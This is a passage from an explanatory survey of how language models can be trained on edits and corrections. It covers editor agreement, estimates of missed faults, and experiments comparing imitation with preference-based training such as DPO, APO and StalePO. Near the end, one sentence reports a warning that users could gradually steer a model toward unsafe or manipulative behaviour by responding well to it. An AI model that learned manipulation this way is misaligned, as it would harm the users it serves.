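All three writers objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another wrote a new image of numbers racing upward, and the third deleted it. Two called the phrase a cliché and one called it unnecessary explanation, and both labels seem fair. Their final versions have little in common, but a developer can conclude with some confidence that the original phrase was bad.

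### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose three doctors correct the reply about ibuprofen. All three change the dose to 10 mg and the month to May but leave the advice on ibuprofen unchanged. Their final versions are identical, so any measure of agreement gives a perfect score to a text that could harm the patient.

Editors who start from the same draft agree partly because they keep the same words. In *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2021) found that grammar-correction systems scored 20 to 40 points higher when people created the reference by correcting the system's output instead of the student's original sentence. Much of that increase is fair, because scoring against the usual references counts valid alternatives as errors. But it also means that texts based on the same draft will look alike regardless of how carefully anyone checked them.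 Anchoring adds to the similarity by biasing every editor in the same direction.

Editors also share gaps in their knowledge. In one of the Heidelberg sentences, a speaker says "I am a nomadic artist", and the machine used the masculine German word for "artist". The reference translation has the feminine form, but the editors saw only the text and could not know that the speaker was a woman. Approval from more editors would not have been better evidence that the masculine form was correct.

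A high score against other people's corrections doesn't prove quality. *Efficient Grammatical Error Correction Via Multi-Task Training and Optimized Training Schedule* (2023) reports that a model matched Bryant and Ng's ten correctors significantly better than they matched one another. A model can do this by making the changes most people make and avoiding unusual ones, even correct ones.

Agreement between editors is more convincing when they start from different drafts. If one doctor corrects a draft that says ibuprofen is fine, another corrects one that says not to take it, and both end up with the same advice, they can't be agreeing just because they saw the same draft.

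### Estimating the faults that nobody found

When two editors work independently, comparing the faults they find can give some idea of how many they both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one editor finds 12 faults in a text and another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second editor found 6 of the first editor's 12, or half. If the second editor also finds half of all the faults, then the 10 they found are half of about 20. In general, if the editors find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

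$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

Together they found $12+10-6=16$ different faults, so about 4 remain unseen.

The same calculation works on the dictated medical notes that Zhou and colleagues studied. Two annotators found 329 errors between them, and both found 171 of those. Whatever each annotator's own total was, the formula estimates at most about 365 errors, so the two would have missed up to about 36.

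The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, and that one editor's success with a fault says nothing about the other's. Real faults break both assumptions. Beck and colleagues' reviewers caught 82% of misspelt values but only 31% of values that broke a definition. Suppose a set of reports has 100 errors of each kind, and two reviewers work independently at those rates:

| | Misspelt values | Broken definitions | Total |
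|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the text | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reviewer | 82 | 31 | 113 |
| Found by both | 67 | 10 | 77 |
| Found by neither | 3 | 48 | 51 |

The formula gives a total of about 166 errors. The reviewers found 149, which would leave 17, but the true number remaining is 51. Both reviewers tend to catch the easy errors, and this overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. If neither editor could ever recognize some fault, such as the advice on ibuprofen, the estimate would not include it. If the editors share blind spots, the estimate of 4 unseen faults in the first example is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

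Counting matters of taste as corrections can make the estimate too high instead. Suppose 3 of the first editor's 12 changes and 3 of the second's 10 were harmless preferences that the other editor didn't share. The editors then corrected 9 and 7 faults, still with 6 in common, and the estimated total falls from 20 to 10.5. They have already found 10 of these, so there may be almost none left. The estimate can also be too high when editors have different skills, because they find fewer of the same faults. Before using the formula, somebody has to decide which changes corrected faults and which corrected the same fault.

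### What to keep when editors disagree

The simplest rule is to keep every version. A developer who picks one at random, or always takes the senior editor's, loses the information in the others. Merging the versions by majority vote can be even worse, and any vote has to be on the whole passage rather than on each word. In the sentence about social media, seven of the ten correctors kept "vital" and seven kept "important". A vote on each word would keep "vital important", although eight of the ten changed that phrase.

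Suppose five doctors correct the reply about ibuprofen:

| Passage in the draft | Doctors who changed it | What they wrote instead |
|---|---|---|
| "20 mg" | 5 of 5 | "10 mg" (all five) |
| "ibuprofen is fine" | 3 of 5 | Avoid it; take it for three days at most; call us first |
| "Keep taking" | 1 of 5 | "Carry on with" |

All five editors agree on the dose, so a model can safely imitate that correction. The three doctors who changed the ibuprofen advice disagree about what to say, but they agree that the draft's claim should be removed. Comparison training can treat each of their versions as better than the draft without anyone having to decide which of the three is best. The lone change to "Keep taking" is probably a matter of taste, although sometimes only one editor notices a real fault.

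The share of editors who changed a passage can also serve as a graded signal. Kreutzer and colleagues gave words a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on one person's marks. With several editors, a developer could use

$$\delta = 0.5-s$$

where $s$ is the share of editors who changed the passage. The words "20 mg" would get −0.5, "ibuprofen is fine" −0.1 and "Keep taking" 0.3. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't test this version, and the right weights would need tuning. But it would discourage the bad advice even though the doctors never agreed on a replacement.

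There is some evidence that such shares carry information beyond a single editor's choices. Sarti and colleagues counted how many of their six translators changed each word and compared the counts with automatic measures of likely errors. The match improved as they included more translators. It improved most for a few measures, including how much the translation model's confidence in a word varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the model. A developer might therefore use a model's uncertainty to decide which passages need several editors, and save money on the rest, but this would miss passages where the model is confidently wrong.

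To learn why the editors disagreed, which the shares don't reveal, a developer could show each doctor a colleague's version and ask whether they would send it. If a doctor who had left the ibuprofen advice alone reads a colleague's warning and says, "I should have caught that", this suggests a mistake. "Either is fine" suggests that both versions are acceptable. A doctor who says, "I'd never be that strict with this patient", has a different purpose or knows something that isn't in the record. Reading a colleague's version takes much less time than writing another one, and it gives the doctor a second chance to notice a fault that the draft had made easy to miss.

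## Experiments that train models on corrections

In theory, a model that imitates final versions ends up about as good as its editors, while a model that learns to prefer the final version to the draft can do better. Researchers have tested this by training the same model with each method on the same corrections. Combining the two methods often works best, but the right method depends on how thorough the editors are and how good the model already is.

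### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues tested their methods on two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails. Their editors were all language models. The articles came from four fields, each with a list of preferences, such as a clear structure or a professional greeting. A small model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote drafts without seeing the list, and a larger one (Qwen 3 32B) edited the drafts to fit it.

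Thorough editors applied every preference on the list, while partial editors applied a random selection each time. Both kinds were editing toward the same ideal text, but a partial editor's changes moved the draft only part of the way there. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of editor and trained a separate model on each set. A thorough editor then corrected each model's output on 200 new tasks. The score is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

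| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and comparison together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

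The results for imitation fit the theory. On summaries, imitation nearly halved the amount of editing when the editors corrected drafts thoroughly, but hardly reduced it when they corrected them only partially. The difference between thorough and partial editors was smaller on emails, perhaps because the email drafts needed only about half as much editing as the summaries to begin with.

Comparison did better than imitation with partial editors on both tasks, as the theory suggests. But on summaries with thorough editors, it did worse than no training at all. Misra and colleagues don't explain this result, but they report that models trained with comparison, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. They cut off the repeated text before scoring.

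The combined method adds the two training objectives, with a weight on imitation. It did far better than either method alone on summaries but didn't help at all on emails with partial editors. Misra and colleagues chose the weight by how well the model predicted edits it hadn't seen, and they suspect this is a poor guide to how much editing the model's own output will need.

The method in the last row keeps all three trained models and learns which to use from the edits it receives. After trying each model once, it picks the one with the lowest value of

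$$\frac{C}{N}-a\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the total editing that the model's drafts have needed so far, $N$ is the number of times the program has used it, $t$ is the number of tasks so far and $a$ is a constant. The second term gives rarely used models another chance. This method didn't come first in any column, but its average was never more than about 0.08 behind the best, while the combined method was 0.15 behind in one case. It suits a developer who doesn't know how thorough the editors are.

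The pattern was similar when a different language model did the final editing. But these partial editors are an easy case, because they skip preferences at random and so correct each one some of the time. A real editor may miss the same fault every time, and this score wouldn't measure that.

### Human corrections of translations

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, used human corrections of 7,000 German translations of English Wikipedia text and 9,290 Russian translations of text from Microsoft Office. Editors had left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, but only 6% of the German ones. Translation companies usually publish the final version and throw away the draft, but comparing the two shows what the editor thought was wrong.

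The researchers trained a language model called Tower-Base, which had not written the drafts. For comparison training they used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the final version and the draft, while IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

As before, $r$ measures how much more probable a text has become since training began. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a program that predicts translation quality, used here without a reference translation. Higher scores are better.

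| Translation | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Human final versions | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Imitation | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Comparison | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Imitation and comparison together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Imitation, then comparison | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Imitation, then both together | 97.6 | 94.8 |

Training the model to imitate its editors brought it almost exactly to their level, and training it on comparisons then took it slightly higher, as the theory predicts. The final model scored 0.6 points above the human final versions in German and 1.0 in Russian. These margins are small, and no human judged the translations.

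The Russian results show why comparison may need imitation first. Untrained Tower-Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text. Comparison only makes the final version more probable relative to the draft, so both can remain very improbable. Imitation directly makes good translations likely.

But imitation also made the faulty drafts more probable, even though Berger and colleagues trained the model only on the final versions. In Russian, the drafts gained even more probability than the final versions did. The researchers suspect that the model represents a draft and its final version in much the same way because the two are so similar.

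Another test measured how often the model gave the final version a higher probability per word than the draft, using only pairs in which the editor had changed something. In German, the share was 58% before training, 62% after imitation and 70% after imitation followed by comparison, which still left about three pairs in ten where the model did not rate the final version above the faulty draft.

### Small revisions and fresh answers

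A final version is usually close to its draft. This makes it harder for a model to learn by imitating the final version, but it may help when training compares the two, because having fewer differences makes it clearer which difference mattered.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this with an AI editor. They had GPT-4-turbo revise answers to 32,000 prompts from a weaker, smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while keeping most of the text. For a second set, GPT-4-turbo answered the same prompts from scratch. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both sets, but the revisions shared more vocabulary with the small model's answers, with an average overlap of 43%, compared with 24% for the fresh answers.

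The researchers trained the small model on each set and tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the largest change during each training run, in percentage points. APO-zero is a form of comparison training the researchers designed.

| Training method | Revisions, first test | Fresh answers, first test | Revisions, second test | Fresh answers, second test |
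|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.65 | +2.45 | +2.70 | +5.05 |
| DPO | +0.55 | −5.00 | +5.05 | −3.10 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 | +5.95 | −4.85 |

Comparison training worked much better with revisions, while imitation training worked better with fresh answers. This makes sense if revisions keep some of the draft's weaknesses, because a model trained to imitate them learns those weaknesses too, while comparison training is mostly unaffected. A developer who plans to use only imitation training might therefore do better to pay people to write answers from scratch, if the cost is similar.

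The best results are somewhat inflated because the researchers took the highest of 18 scores from each run. On another benchmark, which uses an AI judge, imitating fresh answers gained 7.0 points, compared with 5.1 for APO-zero with revisions. The editor was also a much stronger model than the one in training, so nearly every revision was probably an improvement, whereas human edits are less consistent.

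### Which way the probabilities move

DPO rewards the model for increasing $r$ for the final version relative to the draft, but doesn't control how this happens. If the final version gains 2 on the draft, both texts may have become more probable, or both less probable, and DPO gives the same score either way. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that this can do harm when the model is already better than the editor. For example, if the quality of the draft is 6 out of 10, the final version 8 and the model's usual output 9, then making the final version more probable makes the model worse.

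They propose two alternatives, both of which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma\bigl(\beta\,r(x,y')\bigr)+\sigma\bigl(\beta\,r(x,y)\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{down}}=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,r(x,y')\bigr)-\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(x,y')-r(x,y)\,]\bigr)$$

These are the values when $\beta$ is 1 and the gap is 2. For DPO, the table gives the quantity that training minimizes, so lower is better in every column.

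| Change in the final version | Change in the draft | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

APO-zero makes the final version more probable and the draft less probable, which is right when the final version is better than what the model would write. APO-down makes both less probable but lowers the draft more, so the model learns what was wrong with the draft without copying the final version. In a third dataset, where weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers, APO-down did best on both tests, as the researchers had expected.

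### Corrections that a newer model has surpassed

Amazon's editors had corrected translations from older systems, but a newer model already translated better than most of the corrected versions. New corrections would have been expensive, and the old ones were still better than the newer model's output in a few respects, mainly style. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a way to train the model on the old corrections without making it worse in other respects.

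GPT-OSS 120B was trained on about 24,000 corrections of Hindi translations and 10,000 of Turkish ones. An AI classifier had selected Hindi corrections that made the wording more conversational or fixed the punctuation. The Turkish corrections were unfiltered.

The final Hindi versions still resembled the old drafts more than the new model's translations. TER, an estimate of how much editing separates two texts, averaged 0.426 between the final versions and the old drafts, and 0.517 between the final versions and the new translations. The final version was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and to the new translation in 23.7%, and the rest were ties. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that editors kept the old system's wording. That is very likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the new model may write differently from people, and the study had no translations written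 from scratch to check this.

Their training objective has three parts. Let $y_b$ be the new model's own translation before training. The method minimizes

$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\tilde r(x,y')\bigr)-\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,\tilde r(x,y')-\tilde r(x,y)\,]\bigr)+\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,-r(x,y_b)\bigr)$$

where

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\alpha\sum_t D_t$$

1. **A downward push.** The first two terms have the same form as APO-down. They tend to make both the old draft and its correction less probable, the draft most of all.
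2. **An anchor.** The term with $\lambda$ is a penalty that applies only if the model's own earlier translation becomes less probable. It protects what the model already does well.
3. **A word-by-word measure of change.** $D_t$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the word at position $t$ have moved since training began. It is never negative, so changes at different words can't cancel out, as they can in $r$. This is meant to stop the model from settling on a few favorite words.

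Another AI model checked 5,000 test passages on seven points, including style, fluency and accuracy. The table gives the change in the percentage of Hindi passages that passed. The last column gives each model's BLEU score, which is based on the words and phrases its output shares with the old corrections.

| Training method | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
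| None | – | – | – | – | 37.4 |
| Imitation | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 39.1 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | 38.9 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | 41.0 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | 36.4 |

BLEU almost reverses the ranking. Imitation scores highest and StalePO lowest, below even the untrained model. A developer who used the old corrections as references would have rejected the best model. BLEU counts some correct choices as mismatches because the old corrections differ from the style guide. For example, Amazon's style guide calls for the English word "enter" in Hindi letters, but the old corrections used a formal Hindi word.

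Training the model to imitate the corrections hardly improved its style, although the classifier had selected them for their style. StalePO may have done better because it taught the model the direction of the editors' changes, from formal to conversational, and the model could then go further than the editors had.

But accuracy fell by 5.4 points. Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the Hindi passages confirmed the overall pattern. The share that passed every check rose by 13.8 points and fluency rose by 37.3, while accuracy fell by 3.5. Most of the accuracy loss came from minor cases of words left untranslated, and serious problems such as mistranslations and omissions barely changed. That trade-off may be acceptable on a shopping site, but it would not be in instructions for taking a drug.

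In Turkish, the share that passed every check rose by 4.6 points with StalePO and fell by 0.2 points with DPO, and accuracy rose slightly. No humans checked the Turkish results. Amazon also doesn't disclose the actual pass rates, so readers can't tell whether the Hindi gain was from 30% to 45% or from 80% to 95%. Dhaipule and colleagues call the three parts "jointly necessary", but the first two alone produced half the gain.

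StalePO is the wrong method when the corrections are better than the model's output, because it pushes the model away from good texts. Imitation works better in that case. StalePO is also unsuitable when the model is already better in every respect, because the model can't learn anything from the corrections. Imitation suited Berger's German experiment, where the human final versions scored 97.0 and the untrained model 94.8. Before choosing a method, a developer should therefore have people compare a sample of the final versions with the current model's output, without telling them which is which.

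### Professional writers and paid editors

Two experiments from 2025 trained models on human edits to English text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, the enlarged collection from their earlier study of faults in AI prose. They trained one model by imitation to list a paragraph's weak passages, rewrite each one and combine the results. They trained another to score paragraphs, using the writers' preference for the edited version and each paragraph's ratings from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

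The first model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 new drafts, and the researchers discarded any version that scored below its draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen remaining version and the highest-scoring version. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best. Imitating the writers' edits therefore produced only a slight improvement, even after this filtering, while using the scores to choose among the versions helped much more.

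This is some of the best evidence in favor of comparison, because people with no stake in the method judged the results. But the ratings contributed part of the improvement. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality, the most accurate type of scoring model matched the human choice 67.7% of the time when trained only on pairs, 73.4% when trained only on ratings and 74.3% when trained on both. Records of ordinary editing contain the pairs but not the ratings.

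The scoring model also detected partial improvements. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, each edit typically raised the score by about 0.2, although the model was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. But it couldn't properly score texts much better than edited AI prose, because the best edited paragraphs had in effect set the top of its scale. Chakrabarty and colleagues had to add 180 paragraphs that people had written themselves before using the model to compare AI models with prizewinning authors.

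Wang and colleagues report that in the other experiment, run by NVIDIA, the model trained to imitate paid editors returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults.

To fix this, NVIDIA trained a reward model on pairs that set a good edit against either the unchanged draft or a bad edit that ignored the comments. Further training with this reward model stopped the copying, but the benchmark scores hardly moved. The score on difficult prompts rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error, and the score on easy prompts fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

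The comments may have mattered as much as the edits. When the researchers trained an editing model on the same final versions without the comments, its edits lowered the score on difficult prompts from 85.0 to 84.5. This difference is also small, but it suggests that developers should record why an editor changed something.

### Undoing some of the edits before training

Another approach keeps imitation training but changes the target. Jeong and colleagues, who had found that clinicians often add facts the model couldn't know, built a set of simulated edits from the records of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited these to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary. Nurse practitioners checked a sample of 25 edits and considered all of them reasonable.

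The researchers then split the edits to each summary into the smallest single-purpose changes. They reversed additions that the records didn't support and changes that reflected one clinician's personal style. Training on the filtered summaries still made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', and it largely avoided the unsupported claims that came from training on the unfiltered ones. The best training target was therefore a filtered version that no clinician had approved.

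Imitation doesn't necessarily work well even when people write the target replies without an AI draft. Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on 144,000 replies that clinicians had written to patients themselves. On one test set, imitation raised the share of each AI draft that a clinician could keep from 7% to 15%, but the share of what the clinician wanted to say that the draft covered fell from 26% to 16%. The score combining these two measures rose from 0.10 to 0.14. A version of DPO that used AI agents to create the preferred replies also scored 0.14. Clinicians answer the same message very differently, so no method could have come close to a perfect score.

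### Learning from what users write next

People often respond to a bad answer by complaining instead of correcting it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on such messages, without a corrected final version. The method relies on the fact that a model can usually identify what was wrong with its answer once the user has pointed it out.

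Let $o$ be the user's next message and $y_i$ the $i$-th word of the answer. The model calculates the probability of each word twice, once as usual and once with the user's message in view:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

If the user's message makes a word less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training makes the model less likely to use that word in future. Suppose the doctor responds to the draft about ibuprofen with "This patient has high blood pressure". Given that message, the model should give a lower probability to "fine" after "ibuprofen is", so training would discourage the bad advice. The doctor doesn't have to write a better reply, and the rest of the draft doesn't become a target.

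The researchers trained models on 14,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models, taken from a collection weighted toward conversations in which users gave feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, including from 83.9 to 85.0 on following precise instructions and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

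Imitating the answers in the same conversations lowered the smaller model's helpfulness score from 37.9 to 18.9, while learning from the users' messages raised it to 46.1. Nobody had corrected the answers, and weaker models had written some of them, so this isn't a fair test of imitating final versions. It does show that a follow-up message can be useful even when the text it refers to is a bad target. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't compare learning from users' messages with training on human corrections of the same answers.

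Like marking errors, writing a follow-up message takes little effort and lets the user object to a fault without knowing how to fix it. But it can't reveal a fault that the user didn't notice, and about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the collection had no follow-up. When users changed the subject, the method often treated this as neutral or mildly positive evidence about the previous answer, so it can slightly favor an answer whose fault the user never mentioned.

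Users may also ask for the wrong things. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could gradually steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behavior by responding well to such behavior. A doctor's final version, by contrast, is at least something the doctor was willing to sign.

### Which signal worked best

None of these experiments included a serious fault that every editor missed, which is the case where the theory predicts the worst results. Most of them also measured success with benchmarks or AI judges, which may miss the same faults as the editors. The table shows which signal did best in each experiment, but the rows are not directly comparable.

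| Experiment | Editors | Signal that worked best | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues, summaries | Language models, thorough or partial | Imitation and comparison together | Amount of editing by a language model |
| Misra and colleagues, emails | Language models, thorough or partial | Comparison | Amount of editing by a language model |
| Berger and colleagues | People correcting another system's translations | Imitation, then both together | Program that predicts translation quality |
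| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | A stronger language model | Comparison with close revisions | Questions with known answers |
| Dhaipule and colleagues | People correcting an older, weaker system | Comparison that avoids copying the final version | AI judge, and translators for Hindi |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Professional writers | Comparison and ratings, used to choose among imitated edits | Rankings by professional writers |
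| Wang and colleagues | Paid editors following comments | Imitation, then comparison with bad edits and unchanged drafts (small, mixed gains) | Benchmarks, mostly with AI judges |
| Jeong and colleagues | A language model following clinicians' summaries | Imitation after undoing unsuitable edits | Similarity to clinicians' summaries and support in the records |
| Seegmiller and colleagues | None (clinicians wrote their own replies) | Imitation and comparison, with similar small gains | Estimated amount of editing |
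| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None (users sent follow-up messages) | Follow-up messages | Benchmarks |
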